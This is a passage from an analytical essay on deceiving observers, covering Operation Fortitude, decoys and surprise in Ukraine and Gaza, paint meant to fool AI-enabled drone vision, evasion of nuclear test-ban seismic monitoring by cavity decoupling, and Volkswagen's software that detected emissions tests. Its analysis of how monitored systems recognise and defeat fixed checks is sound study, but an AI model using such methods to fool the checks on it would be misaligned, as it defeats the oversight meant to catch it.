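Jodl said after the war that 150,000 of the German troops in Norway were there as insurance against an Allied landing, and writers often credit this to Fortitude North. But in December 1943, before Fortitude began, Hitler had already called a landing there certain. He thought the British would find it intolerable for Russian troops to reach Narvik.

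Maxmin takes the traditional view and credits Fortitude with the light American losses at Utah Beach, where the defenders were few and poorly supplied. This is a weak example because Utah is on the peninsula Hitler had ordered his generals to reinforce in May. Fortitude probably saved a great many Allied lives in June and July, but the landing would likely have succeeded without it.

### Why a sensible commander might still guard Calais

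Hesketh thought the Germans were credulous because strategic deception concerns places the enemy can seldom see into. Dangers there seem larger than they are, and people accept the few scraps of information too readily. This explanation is convincing for a service with as few good sources as Germany had. But a careful commander who knew that his sources were poor should have discounted their reports.

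*Lying for Strategic Advantage*, by the economist Vincent Crawford (2003), starts from the Allied decision to feint at Calais and attack Normandy. If everyone is fully rational and lying itself has no downside, a feint should have no effect, because the Allies would threaten Calais whatever they intended and the Germans would ignore it. Crawford therefore allows for some players on each side who are not fully strategic, such as attackers who go for the most valuable target and defenders who believe what they are told.

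A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this changes the result. An undefended Calais is worth 2 to the Allies and an undefended Normandy is worth 1, because Calais is closer to Germany. Germany loses whatever the Allies gain.

| Allied gain | Germans defend Calais | Germans defend Normandy |
|---|---|---|
| Allies attack Calais | 0 | 2 |
| Allies attack Normandy | 1 | 0 |

Suppose a fully rational German commander sees a threat to Calais. He thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the Allies are clever and will attack Normandy, and a 40 per cent chance that they are straightforward and will attack Calais. An attack on an undefended Normandy would mean a loss of 1, and an attack on an undefended Calais a loss of 2. His expected loss is 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 if he defends Calais and 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 if he defends Normandy. He should defend Calais, even though he thinks the attack will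 probably come in Normandy.

The clever Allies can work this out too. If they feint at Calais and attack Normandy, they find Normandy undefended and gain 1. If they feint at Normandy and attack Calais, they succeed only against Germans who believe the feint. If a third of German commanders believe it, the expected gain is 2 × ⅓, or about 0.67, so Normandy is the better choice even though it is the less valuable target.

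Crawford finds that in equilibria of this kind, rational players exploit the others without being fooled themselves. The German in the example has accurate beliefs and still loses Normandy. In other cases, the rational players' caution protects everyone on their side, including those who would have believed the lie.

Real German commanders had further reasons to hold Calais. Hitler's directive of November 1943 gave special priority to the places from which Germany planned to bombard England, many of which were around Calais.

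Crawford's model describes a single choice, but the Germans faced that choice again every week. Suppose they began 80 per cent sure that the Allies were planning a second landing, and thought a planned landing had a 20 per cent chance of taking place each week. After seven weeks without a landing, they should have been only about 46 per cent sure. One double agent had predicted an attack at Dieppe or Abbeville within two or three days of 13 June, and nothing happened. The agents had to keep giving the Germans reasons to wait. In late June, Tate claimed to have obtained the railway schedule for moving FUSAG to its ports. The model doesn't cover this part of the deception, where feedback was most useful.

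### Beliefs and sensors

Feedback helps a story last. As a rough illustration, suppose that each week there is a 15 per cent chance that something contradicts the story badly enough to destroy it. The chance that it survives seven weeks is 0.85⁷, or 32 per cent. If the deceiver can see the enemy's doubts and fix four out of five of these contradictions in time, the weekly risk falls to 3 per cent and the chance of surviving seven weeks rises to 81 per cent.

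An observer may therefore lose more by revealing what it believes than by revealing its sensors. If its sensors become known, it can add new ones, but an enemy who is reading its estimates will soon discover that something new is changing them and can start inventing an explanation.

India's success in 1998 limits this argument. India also had to keep its secret for about seven weeks, and it had nothing like the Enigma decrypts. It had a little feedback, since Washington had protested in 1995 as soon as it thought a test was coming, and its silence in April 1998 suggested that it had noticed nothing. But India mostly managed without feedback because it wanted the Americans to go on believing that nothing was happening, and an apparently quiet test site did not contradict that. In Fortitude, the Allies had to explain away an army that was already fighting in France. Knowing the sensors and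 indicators may be enough to hide something, but feedback becomes valuable when the observer keeps receiving evidence against the false story.

Knowing what an observer believes is also not enough to control those beliefs. In late May 1944 the Allies knew that Germany was growing suspicious about Normandy, but bombing the Seine bridges was part of the real invasion, and no double agent could hide that evidence.

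## Deception in wars with dense sensors since 2022

In 1944 Allied fighters kept most German aircraft away from southern England, so few Germans could check whether the tanks there were real. Neither army in Ukraine has that protection. Drones watch both sides of the front, commercial satellites photograph the ground behind it, and thermal cameras detect warm engines and bodies at night. Surprise is still possible, although some analysts now doubt that an army can manoeuvre at all against an enemy who sees this much. Ukraine has surprised Russia more than once, and in October 2023 Hamas surprised Israel across one of the most closely watched borders in the world.

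### What each army can see

*Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk et al., 2026) traces how sensors spread over four years of fighting. Drones were first used for simple scouting and later as weapons, some partly coordinated by AI. Commercial satellites now provide almost continuous surveillance, and tens of thousands of satellite terminals relay the results to units in the field. Ukrainian programs such as Kropyva and Delta help commanders sort the reports, which shortens the time between spotting a target and firing at it. People still decide what to attack, and AI mostly does narrow jobs such as sifting drone video, identifying targets and steering a drone through the end of its flight, when jamming may cut its radio link.

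Valery Zaluzhny, Ukraine's former commander-in-chief, has described "a 10-15 kilometer zone of absolute death" along the front. Small Wars Journal's *Deception on the Transparent Battlefield* (2025), which quotes him, reports that some analysts now think large-scale manoeuvre is impossible.

Massing an army unnoticed has become very hard because each added vehicle raises the chance of detection. If each vehicle moving up for an attack has a 3 per cent chance of being spotted by a drone, ten vehicles have a 74 per cent chance of all getting through unnoticed, but a hundred have only about a 5 per cent chance. The true odds for a large force may be a little better, because vehicles in one convoy tend to be spotted or missed together. But a large force also needs fuel lorries, ammunition dumps and radios, any of which can reveal it.

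Sługocki (2026), in *War under exposure*, finds that the Russian and Ukrainian armies have repeatedly fallen back on fortified positions and artillery, and that constant observation has narrowed their choices. His article combines other institutions' assessments, so it is not an independent count. The stalemate is also limited evidence about the effect of sensors, because Ukraine might have settled into trench warfare with far fewer cameras. Sługocki cites an argument that the political scientist John Mearsheimer made in 1983, long before small drones, that attackers struggle wherever the defenders are numerous and their positions are deep.

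He also thinks that seeing the battlefield has not given either army control. Information has often arrived faster than headquarters could use it, because tired units under fire have little time to study what their sensors collect. Deception can therefore still work where concealment fails. So Lieber and Press may be right that hiding is getting harder, and Geist may still be right that AI will help hiders more than seekers.

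### Wooden launchers and cheap cameras

Decoys offer the most direct evidence that dense sensors can be fooled, but nearly all the numbers come from people with a reason to exaggerate. In August 2022 Ukrainian officials told the *Washington Post* that wooden copies of HIMARS, an American rocket launcher, had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles in a few weeks, a claim that nobody outside the two armies could check.

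Two American air-defence officers, writing for the Modern War Institute, conclude from Russia's own claims that it had been destroying decoys of Ukraine's Patriot air-defence systems. By May 2025 Russian officials had claimed to have destroyed at least five Patriot systems, and later that year they claimed as many as five more. Ukraine had received only seven batteries by October 2025, and it was still using Patriots to shoot down missiles.

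Decoys probably explain some of the gap between the number of systems Russia claimed to have destroyed and the number delivered to Ukraine. But Russia would have reason to inflate its successes even if Ukraine had no decoys, and a strike that damaged one radar could be recorded as a destroyed "system", so the gap alone doesn't show why the claims were wrong.

The officers explain more convincingly how such crude decoys can work. Jamming and air defences make it risky to fly a good surveillance drone near the front, so both armies use cheap ones with poor video. At that resolution, painted wood and parts from broken equipment look real enough. A small team stays nearby to move the pieces around, and after a strike it acts as if it had lost something valuable, which gives Russia false feedback. Real Patriot crews also restrict their radar transmissions, so a silent decoy doesn't stand out.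 An army with thousands of cameras may therefore have very few good ones near a decoy, which only has to fool the cameras that are there.

A decoy only has to fool the enemy until the real unit has fired its missiles or moved. Analysts sometimes recognise the decoy afterwards, when they review the video of the strike.

Exercises show in more detail why using several sensors may not prevent deception. In *Train to Lie* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), Turner Shaw, an American cavalry officer, describes one in Alaska. His unit knew that its opponents liked to detect a radio signal first and then send a drone to look at the source. It left radios transmitting in empty areas, beside heated tents and false snowmobile tracks. The opponents picked up the signal and sent a drone, which found the heat and tracks. On some occasions they launched attack drones at an empty tent. The radio receiver and the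 thermal camera had no technical weakness in common, but the unit could deceive both because it knew the order in which the opponents used them.

In another exercise, in Finland, his unit laid dummy mines that halted the leading tanks. After clearing them, the attackers advanced less carefully and drove into a real minefield. These are an officer's recollections of his own successes in exercises rather than combat, and he doesn't say how many decoys failed. Still, they match Whaley's finding that a false alert can make an enemy careless.

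Cheap weapons make decoys less useful because an attacker can afford to strike every possible target. Suppose an army finds five launchers and knows that four are wooden. It has a 20 per cent chance of hitting the real launcher if it has one cruise missile, but if it has five attack drones it can hit all five launchers and waste only four drones. Ukraine's air defences faced a similar problem when Russia sent large numbers of cheap drones, some of them decoys. Ukraine at first fired expensive missiles at them. Kostiuk and colleagues describe how it turned to guns and cheap interceptor drones, which can attack anything that approaches. An observer can tolerate a lot of deception when responding to a false target costs little, but cheap weapons don't help if a mistaken response would kill an innocent person or start a war.

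### Surprising an enemy who is watching

Decoys usually protect one unit for a few hours. Surprising an army is more ambitious. An attacker can conceal the signs of an attack from the sensors, let the sensors record those signs but make them look innocent, or move so fast that the enemy understands what is happening too late.

Dense sensors weaken concealment the most. They also make speed less reliable, because an enemy who can strike within minutes of a sighting doesn't need much warning. They seem to be much less effective against deception that relies on looking ordinary.

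Ukraine's invasion of the Russian region of Kursk is the best large-scale example of making preparations for an attack look routine. Ukrainian troops crossed the border on 6 August 2024 and surprised weak Russian forces. According to Small Wars Journal, only a handful of senior officers had planned the operation. Units moved to the area supposedly to train or exchange equipment. Ukraine had already raided across the border there, and rumours of a Russian offensive in the same area gave it an obvious reason to send more troops. It also claimed that it could not attack before 2025, which Russia's leaders were inclined to believe. When the attack began, jamming and air defences kept Russian commanders from seeing clearly what was happening.

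An army prepares a cover story only if it expects the enemy to see something. Ukraine seems to have assumed that Russia would notice the troops, and it tried to influence how Russia interpreted them. This is fairly strong evidence that an army can sometimes mislead the enemy about the purpose of a concentration of forces, but weak evidence that it can still hide one.

Defense One's *Ukraine and the future of deception in war* compares Kursk with Fortitude, mainly because both used false signals and decoys and confirmed what the enemy already believed. Kursk was more like India's nuclear tests in one important respect, because Ukraine wanted Russia to go on doing nothing, as India wanted the United States to. Ukraine's story had to last only until the first troops crossed the border, whereas Fortitude's had to last for weeks after the landing. Once Russia knew where the Ukrainians were, it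 could attack them with drones and artillery, and by the following spring it had retaken nearly all the ground. It is still unclear, even after Kursk, whether any army could now keep up a false story like Fortitude's in the middle of a battle.

The drone strikes of 1 June 2025 needed no concentration of troops. Ukraine smuggled small, cheap drones into Russia in ordinary-looking cargo trucks, parked the trucks near several air bases, some of them thousands of kilometres from the front, and launched the drones at the bombers there. President Volodymyr Zelensky said that Ukraine used 117 drones. Ukraine's security service claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, while American officials estimated that about 20 were hit, of which about ten were destroyed.

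In a satellite photograph, the trucks from which Ukraine launched drones inside Russia would have looked like any other trucks. Scanning every truck would not have solved the problem either. Suppose that a country has a million trucks on its roads and that five of them carry drones. Even if a scanner were a thousand times more likely to flag a truck with drones than one without, a flagged truck would have only about one chance in 200 of carrying them. The trick will probably work less well a second time, because guards can search just the trucks that stop near air bases, which are far fewer. Launching from nearby also left the defenders only minutes to react after the drones appeared, and most of Russia's air defences could do nothing about a threat that began inside the country.

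Three weeks later, the United States relied mainly on concealment when it bombed Iran's nuclear sites. Small Wars Journal says only that the B-2 bombers used deception to hide the time and place of the attack from Iran. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told a press conference the next morning that seven bombers had flown east with very little radio communication, while others flew west over the Pacific as a decoy. People who follow military flights on public websites noticed the westward group, and news organisations reported that bombers seemed to be heading for Guam.

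This looks like a deception aimed at a public channel, but Caine didn't say the planners had flight-tracking websites in mind. It is also unclear whether the decoys mattered. Nobody has shown that Iran's commanders believed the bombers were going to Guam, and Israel had already spent more than a week destroying Iranian air defences, so stealth bombers might well have got through without the decoys.

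The attack near Lyptsi, in the Kharkiv region, was much smaller. According to Ryan and Singer, in December 2024 Ukrainian drones dropped loudspeakers behind the Russian lines and played recordings of Ukrainian voices, so that it sounded as if soldiers were there. Dozens of unmanned ground vehicles then attacked a position where the Russians weren't expecting it. Some cleared mines and others fired machine guns, with small attack drones overhead, and they took a section of trench without any Ukrainian soldier crossing the line.

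The Ukrainian armed forces helped Ryan and Singer with their research visits, and Ryan and Singer don't say how much the loudspeakers contributed. The robots may have mattered more. An army that attacks with machines can accept being seen, because the enemy's first shots don't kill anyone. But the attack gained only one section of trench, and Kostiuk and colleagues still regard ground robots as experimental, partly because the enemy sees them on the last part of their route.

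### The Gaza border on 7 October 2023

Israel's border with Gaza better shows what happens when an adversary can study one fixed system for years. Israel had built a fence with cameras, radar and other sensors, and towers with machine guns that soldiers fired remotely from a base. Hamas could see much of this from its own side and watch how Israeli troops reacted whenever somebody approached the fence.

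Hamas had evidently learned a great deal about Israel's defences. The *New York Times* reported in November 2023 that Israel had obtained a Hamas plan of attack more than a year earlier. The plan called for a barrage of rockets, drones to knock out the cameras and automated guns, and gunmen crossing by paraglider, by motorcycle and on foot. It also gave the locations of Israeli forces and communications hubs. Israeli officers judged that an attack on that scale was beyond Hamas's ability.

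On the morning of 7 October Hamas carried out a very similar attack. Rockets sent Israeli soldiers into shelters, small drones dropped explosives on cameras, communications towers and remote-controlled guns, and thousands of attackers went through the fence. They killed about 1,200 people and took about 250 hostages.

Destroying a camera warns the defender, whose screens go blank, so it is neither deception nor denial in the usual sense. Hamas could give that warning and still succeed because it was faster than the Israeli response. The remote system was meant to let a small garrison hold a long border, so when it failed, too few soldiers were nearby to take its place. Few of Israel's many sensors on that border were independent of one another. The cameras and the guns also depended on the same communications, so an attack on the towers could blind and disarm the defenders together.

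In February 2025, the Israeli army published the main findings of its own inquiries, which attributed the failure more to assumptions than to equipment. Senior officers believed that Hamas was deterred and did not want a full-scale war. They assumed it could cross the border at eight points at most, but it used more than 60 routes. The night before the attack, they received some signs of trouble, including Hamas fighters switching their phones to Israeli SIM cards, but the officers who discussed these signs found less alarming explanations. Soldiers who watched the border cameras had also reported Hamas rehearsing for months.

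An army investigating itself has reasons to prefer some explanations to others, and these inquiries did not examine the government's decisions. But their findings on this point are hard to dispute, because Israel already had the plan. Better cameras would have shown the observers the rehearsals more clearly, but the officers who received their reports would still have taken the rehearsals for ordinary training or bravado.

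Hamas had encouraged this. It stayed out of the fighting between Israel and Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group in Gaza, in August 2022 and again in May 2023, and many Israelis took its restraint as a sign that it preferred to govern Gaza quietly. It is uncertain how much of that restraint was planned deception, but it would have reassured Israel either way.

The case is evidence against relying on a known, fixed system, but it is weaker evidence against sensors in general than people sometimes claim. Hamas needed Israel to underestimate it as well as to depend on the fence. If Israel had taken the captured plan seriously, it could have kept more troops near the border at little cost compared with the fence, and the blank screens would then have been a useful alarm.

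### Striped trucks and machine vision

In late May 2026, photographs began to appear of Russian army trucks painted in patterns that seem meant to confuse AI-enabled drones. The War Zone's *Russian Trucks Get 'Dazzle' Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* identifies two makes of truck and at least two patterns, one with fairly straight black and white stripes and one with swirling, leaf-like shapes. The paint even covers the wheels and tyres. It recalls the "dazzle" camouflage that the Royal Navy adopted in 1917, which made it harder for a submarine's crew to judge a ship's course and speed.

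Russia had good reason to try deception because Ukraine was attacking its supply trucks far behind the front, often with the Hornet, an American-made drone that costs about $4,600 and uses software to help find and follow its targets. Vesti.bg's *Тактика от 100 години*, a Bulgarian summary of a report in *The Telegraph*, says strikes between 30 and 180 kilometres behind the line increased fourfold from February to May. Tochnyi, a group that checks such attacks using public evidence, located 130 strikes on Russian logistics vehicles in May.

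The paint might work because of how such software learns. Engineers show a program many pictures, some with trucks and some without, and it learns for itself which features mark a truck. These may be features that a person would never use. Todd Humphreys, an engineer at the University of Texas, says in the Radionavigation Laboratory's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026) that the stripes push a truck "out of distribution", meaning that it no longer resembles the pictures in the training set. The program may then fail to recognise a truck that a person would easily identify.

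It is unknown whether the zebra paint has saved any Russian trucks. One Russian military blogger quoted in Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in 'zebra' camouflage* (2026), a reprint of a France 24 article, thought the paint was unlikely to affect modern software, but said only combat would tell. Paint also does little to hide a warm engine from thermal cameras. Branka Marijan, a researcher on military technology, pointed out in the same article that Ukrainian drones reportedly carry these as well as ordinary cameras.

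A more basic reason to doubt the markings is that people still fly most of these drones. Infobae's *Cómo esconderse de los drones asesinos* (2026), a translation from *The Economist*, notes that a human operator is unlikely to be fooled by them. Stripes may even help the operator, since a black and white truck is much easier to spot than a dark green one. The War Zone suggests that the paint is meant for the earlier stage, when software searches for targets by itself, and not for the final attack.

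The paint's value to Russia depends on how much of the searching Ukraine does with software and how that software is trained. Suppose that a human operator detects 60 per cent of plain trucks and 70 per cent of striped ones, while the software detects 80 per cent of plain trucks and 40 per cent of striped ones. The paint then helps Russia only if software does more than a fifth of the searching. If Ukraine retrains the software to detect striped trucks more easily than plain ones, the paint helps Ukraine whether a human or the software is searching.

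The obvious response is to retrain the software, which may not take long. Humphreys expects any one pattern to work only briefly, though he thinks the software would need thousands of pictures of painted trucks. Brave1, a Ukrainian government body that promotes military technology, told *The Economist* that Russia was adapting but that Ukraine was adapting faster, though Brave1 has an interest in saying so. Since nothing else on the battlefield looks like a zebra-striped truck, the stripes themselves could become a way to identify one.

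Russia could respond by changing the pattern every few weeks, and the programmers might spend a lot of effort on each new design for very little gain. Aggressive retraining can also endanger civilians. Marijan warns that software trained too hard on one pattern may start to flag things that merely resemble it, such as a logo on a civilian van.

Russia's bombers began to appear with old tyres laid across their wings in about August 2023. Observers guessed that the tyres were meant to confuse missiles and drones that compare sensor images with a stored image. A year later Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of the American military command for the Middle East, said that tyres on the wings made it hard for many computer vision models to recognise a plane. The War Zone treats this as confirmation of its guess about the tyres. Moore's statement does confirm that the idea is sound, but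 Moore did not say that the tyres had caused any weapon to miss a bomber.

Measuring the paint's effect would require comparing the loss rates of striped and plain trucks on the same roads in the same weeks. A count of strikes such as Tochnyi's isn't enough, because nobody outside the Russian army knows how many trucks of each kind are on the roads. Pictures of burning striped trucks wouldn't show that the paint fails, since even very good camouflage wouldn't prevent every loss.

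More than three years before the striped trucks appeared, researchers at RAND, an American research institute, examined attacks designed to hide objects from American military AI. Academic papers had made such attacks look easy. In 2017, for instance, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology produced a plastic turtle that a computer mistook for a rifle. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) found that many of these attacks would be impractical in the field, because the attacker has to know a lot about the system and then get the misleading pattern in front of it. They thought that older, simpler methods of hiding were often cheaper and more effective.

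The striped trucks are consistent with this. The kind of laboratory attack RAND studied is fitted closely to a particular program, whereas the Russian paint seems to rely on software's general weakness at handling unfamiliar things, so the painters don't need a copy of the program. In that sense the stripes, and the even simpler tyres, are closer to the simple methods that RAND recommended taking seriously.

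But RAND's reassurance was about US Defense Department systems, and it may not apply to cheap drones. Zhang and colleagues say that combining different types of sensor reduces the risk further, but each extra sensor adds weight and cost to a drone that its owner expects to lose. They also advised the department to estimate how much more effective attacks would become if information about its models leaked. An army that sends thousands of drones over enemy territory has to plan for such leaks, because it must assume that the enemy will recover some of them intact.

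## Monitoring systems whose methods are published

Some observers publish their methods, whereas an army tries to keep the details of its drones from the enemy. Anyone can look up the coordinates of the stations that monitor the world for nuclear tests. Until 2015 a carmaker could read, second by second, how regulators would drive its cars in the standard emissions test. States with nuclear reactors knew which buildings international inspectors would visit and roughly when. The nuclear-test network has still been hard to fool, except about small explosions. But Volkswagen cheated the emissions test for years, and Iraq built a nuclear weapons programme that its inspectors never saw.

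### How the test-ban network works

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, bans all nuclear explosions. It is not yet in force, but its organisation in Vienna, the CTBTO, already runs the International Monitoring System. CTBTO (2026) reported in February that 307 of the planned 337 facilities were operating. Most of the facilities are stations, and the rest are laboratories. The National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012), an assessment for the American government, describes the four kinds of station.

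| Kind of station | Planned number | What it records | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seismic | 170 | Waves through rock | Underground tests |
| Radionuclide | 80 | Radioactive particles and, at 40 stations, xenon gas | Showing that an explosion was nuclear |
| Infrasound | 60 | Very low-pitched sound in air | Tests in the atmosphere |
| Hydroacoustic | 11 | Sound in water | Tests at sea |

An underground explosion sends waves through the Earth in every direction. Fifty of the seismic stations transmit continuously to Vienna, where computers detect sudden increases in ground shaking. The computers then search for a single place and time that would explain the signals at several stations, and analysts review the result. The other 120 seismic stations supply recordings that help to locate the event.

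The waves also help show what caused them. An explosion pushes rock outwards, whereas an earthquake slides one block past another, so they produce different proportions of compression waves and shear waves. Seismometers can't distinguish a nuclear explosion from a chemical one of the same size, but monitoring stations can identify a nuclear explosion by its radioactive xenon if the gas escapes from the ground and the wind carries it to them.

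Knowing where the stations are doesn't help a tester much, because he can't stop the waves from reaching them. The finished network will have at least three of its continuously transmitting stations within about 2,200 kilometres of any point on land. Forging the data would also be difficult, because the stations authenticate what they send and any member state can keep its own copy. A forgery might also conflict with records from thousands of seismometers that scientists run for other purposes.

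The United States has better sensors than the public network, but the National Research Council notes that secrecy limits how the country can use them in diplomacy. Washington had this problem in 1995, when it showed India a satellite photograph. A government can base an accusation on the public network's data without revealing any secrets.

### How small a test can be and still be detected

Most of the seismic stations were already working when the 2012 assessment was written. The National Academies, which included the council, judged that the network could detect ordinary underground tests well below 1 kiloton (1,000 tons of TNT) anywhere in the world, with 90 per cent confidence. In November 2026, Robert Floyd, who heads the CTBTO, told the Russian journalist Черненко in *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям* that the network can now detect 500 tons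 anywhere, about a thirtieth of the Hiroshima bomb, and that its designers had aimed for 1,000 tons. Floyd expects further improvement but says the threshold will never get close to zero.

In well-covered regions the network can detect explosions much smaller than 500 tons. At Novaya Zemlya, Russia's Arctic test site, the National Research Council put the detection threshold at about 15 tons.

The network detected all six of North Korea's tests between 2006 and 2017. The first was probably smaller than a kiloton, and a Canadian station detected traces of xenon from it about two weeks later. The last yielded 100 to 250 kilotons, according to RTVI's *Ученые связали ядерные испытания в КНДР с тысячей землетрясений*, a report on a paper in *Science*. These detections are weak evidence that the network would catch a hidden test, because North Korea announced its tests and made no attempt to muffle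 them. No station found radioactive gas after the 2009 test, so a well-sealed explosion may leave only seismic evidence. The tests also disturbed old faults. Researchers counted 1,399 small earthquakes near the site between 2008 and 2025, and these make another small explosion there harder to recognise.

On 13 May 1998, two days after its larger nuclear tests, India announced that it had carried out two small ones with a combined yield of about 800 tons. No seismic station outside the country is known to have recorded them, although one in Pakistan was only about 740 kilometres away and had recorded the earlier explosions clearly. Loose, dry ground may have weakened the waves, but the National Research Council suggests that weak rock reduces them only about threefold, which would still have left a signal like that of a 270-ton test. India probably overstated the yield, though outsiders can't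 tell from the lack of a seismic signal whether a test was small, well muffled or a failure.

### Muffling an explosion in a cavity

In an ordinary underground test, the blast melts and crushes the surrounding rock and sends out strong waves. If engineers put the device at the center of a large cavity instead, most of the energy goes into raising the gas pressure, and the walls flex and spring back. Seismologists call this decoupling, and the decoupling factor is how many times smaller this makes the waves.

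Nearly all the evidence on muffling nuclear explosions in cavities comes from two tests in salt. In 1966 the United States set off a nuclear explosion with a yield of 380 tons in a cavity left by an earlier test in Mississippi, which reduced the seismic waves by a factor of about 70. Ten years later, the Soviet Union set off an explosion of 8 to 10 kilotons in a cavity 74 metres wide at Azgir, in Kazakhstan. The cavity was too small for an explosion that large, so the waves were reduced by a factor of only 12 to 15.

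The National Research Council reports that stations in Europe and Asia, and as far away as Canada, recorded the Azgir test at magnitude 4.06, and that news reports at the time identified it as a muffled nuclear test. The seismologist Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, gives less detail and writes that the test went undetected outside the Soviet Union.

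Muffling by a factor of 70 makes a 1-kiloton test look like one of about 15 tons. In theory, a state could hide 35 kilotons under the network's 500-ton threshold, but the cavity would be very difficult to dig. Fully muffling a 5-kiloton explosion about 900 metres down in salt requires a spherical cavity 73 metres across, which means digging out roughly 200,000 cubic metres. The volume needed is proportional to the yield, so 35 kilotons would require a sphere about 140 metres across. Experts generally think muffling is impractical above 10 kilotons.

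Calculating how well a cavity will work is also difficult. Before the Mississippi test, a computer model predicted a factor of 125, but the test showed about 70. Later models, adjusted to match that result, predicted 50 to 65 for Azgir. A cheat who relied on such calculations might discover only after the explosion that the cavity was too small.

Muffling a nuclear test also weakens fast vibrations less than slow ones. For a 10-kiloton test, the calculated reduction is about 70-fold for slow waves but about 15-fold for waves at ten vibrations a second. Modern seismometers can pick up these faster waves where the rock carries them well, as it does in most of Russia and all of North Korea.

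A state could reuse a cavity from an old explosion, but the original blast must have been 14 to 20 times larger than the one the cavity will hide. All eight Soviet cavities big enough for a fully muffled test of a kiloton or more are in Kazakhstan or Uzbekistan, so Russia lost them when the Soviet Union broke up. Observers know where they are, and the areas have few earthquakes that might mask a test.

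Even a perfectly muffled test can leak radioactive gas through cracks in the rock, so radionuclide sensors may detect a test that seismic sensors miss, although salt may seal in both the gas and the particles. A state could also try to hide a test among the large chemical blasts at a mine. In 2002 the National Academies judged that muffling and mine blasts were the only plausible ways to evade the network, and that each carried a substantial risk of detection except at very low yields.

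In 2012 the National Research Council concluded that fully muffled nuclear tests of 1 to 10 kilotons were not credible for the countries that worried the United States. Its reasoning applies less strongly to tests of a few hundred tons.

### The alleged Chinese test of June 2020

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, an American under-secretary of state, accused China of secretly testing a nuclear weapon on 22 June 2020 at Lop Nor, its test site in the western desert. He said China had prepared tests with yields of hundreds of tons and used decoupling to hide its activities. CTBTO (2026) replied the same day that its network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test at the time of the alleged test, and that later, more detailed analysis had not changed that finding.

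Eleven days later, another American official, Christopher Yeaw, said that a station in Kazakhstan, about 720 kilometres away, had recorded a magnitude-2.75 event that was almost certainly "a singular explosion" (Deccan Chronicle, *US Reveals New Details of Alleged Chinese Nuclear Test*). That station belongs to the public network. The CTBTO then confirmed two very small events, 12 seconds apart and far below its 500-ton threshold. It said it could not determine their cause from these data alone. The coordinates it gave are about 60 kilometres apart, which doesn't fit a single explosion well, but locations for such weak events can be badly wrong. China called the allegation "entirely unfounded".

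Ben Dando, of the Norwegian monitoring organisation NORSAR, was more cautious in NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*. He said the mix of waves was consistent with an explosion, but the signal was weak and came from one station, so it could still have been a natural event. If it was a nuclear test, the yield was perhaps tens of tons without muffling, or hundreds of tons or even a kiloton with muffling.

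Rodgers and Bermudez, in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, compared commercial photographs taken in March 2020 and three days after the alleged test. They found no significant change around the tunnels they examined, but the site is large and a muffled test might leave nothing to photograph. They also suggest that the area suits decoupling because it is built into a salt lake. This suggestion is doubtful because a cavity needs thick salt deep underground, and the National Research Council says Lop Nor has no significant thickness of salt.

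Kitov searched the network's recordings from 21 to 23 June again, looking for signals that resembled those of known events. The official bulletin listed one event in the wider region over those days, but Kitov's program found thirty. Their timing suggests that most came from mines and other industry, though no analyst has checked them individually. The method can lower the detection threshold about tenfold, but it needs a known event nearby for comparison, so it would probably be less effective at detecting a test at a new site.

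The public evidence therefore can't show whether the accusation is true. The signal might have come from a muffled test of a few hundred tons or from something harmless. The US government may hold classified evidence, but Yeaw declined to say whether it did.

The treaty allows inspectors to search the site in disputes like this one. In November 2026, 250 experts rehearsed such a search in Namibia, according to Africanews' *Experts gather in Namibia for nuclear test verification exercise* (2026). But real inspections can begin only when the treaty enters into force, which still requires ratification by nine states, including China and the United States.

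Better sensors may narrow the gap. Reuters' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* reports that on 30 September the United States used chemical explosives and tracers in a Nevada tunnel to learn how to recognise decoupled tests. But sensors can't resolve a disagreement about what the treaty bans. Rodgers and Bermudez point out that it never defines a nuclear test, although the United States insists that it forbids any self-sustaining chain reaction. If the United States insists on testing again, they would consider allowing very small tests, perhaps below 500 tons, under open monitoring. This would bring the rule closer to what the network can check, but would weaken the ban.

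### Volkswagen and the test its cars could recognise

Regulators used to measure a new car's exhaust mainly in a laboratory, where the car stood on rollers while a driver followed a published pattern of speeds. The fixed pattern made results repeatable and let regulators compare cars, but it also gave the car's computer a way to recognise the test.

Volkswagen's software monitored the steering wheel, speed, air pressure and the engine's running time. When the readings matched those of a laboratory test, the software kept the pollution controls fully on. On the road it weakened them, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had this software, including nearly 600,000 in the United States.

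Honest and dishonest cars both passed the official test, so the likelihood ratio of a pass was close to 1.

The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, found the cheating almost by accident. It expected American diesels to do well and wanted to use them as an example for Europe. In 2013 engineers at West Virginia University put portable instruments in three cars and drove them on ordinary roads. Two were Volkswagens that passed in a laboratory, but on the road the Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the Passat 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit.

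Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled cars for a software update, but Californian regulators tested them again and still found high emissions. Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015, after regulators threatened to withhold approval for its next models.

American law already banned such software, and in 1998 truck engine makers had agreed to a settlement worth about a billion dollars over a similar trick. Neither the ban nor the settlement deterred Volkswagen, presumably because it thought it was very unlikely to be caught. The scandal has since cost it more than 30 billion euros.

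The European Union began testing new models on public roads in 2017. The rules limit conditions such as temperature and altitude but don't fix the car's speed at each second. Cars could initially emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides, and later about 1.4 times, mainly to allow for errors in the portable instruments. The US Environmental Protection Agency told carmakers it would add its own driving patterns but did not tell them which. Both changes make the test harder to predict while keeping the pollution limit public.

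A manufacturer could still tune a car for the permitted range of road conditions and let it pollute outside that range, but it can no longer pass by programming the car to detect one twenty-minute drive.

### What inspectors didn't see in Iraq

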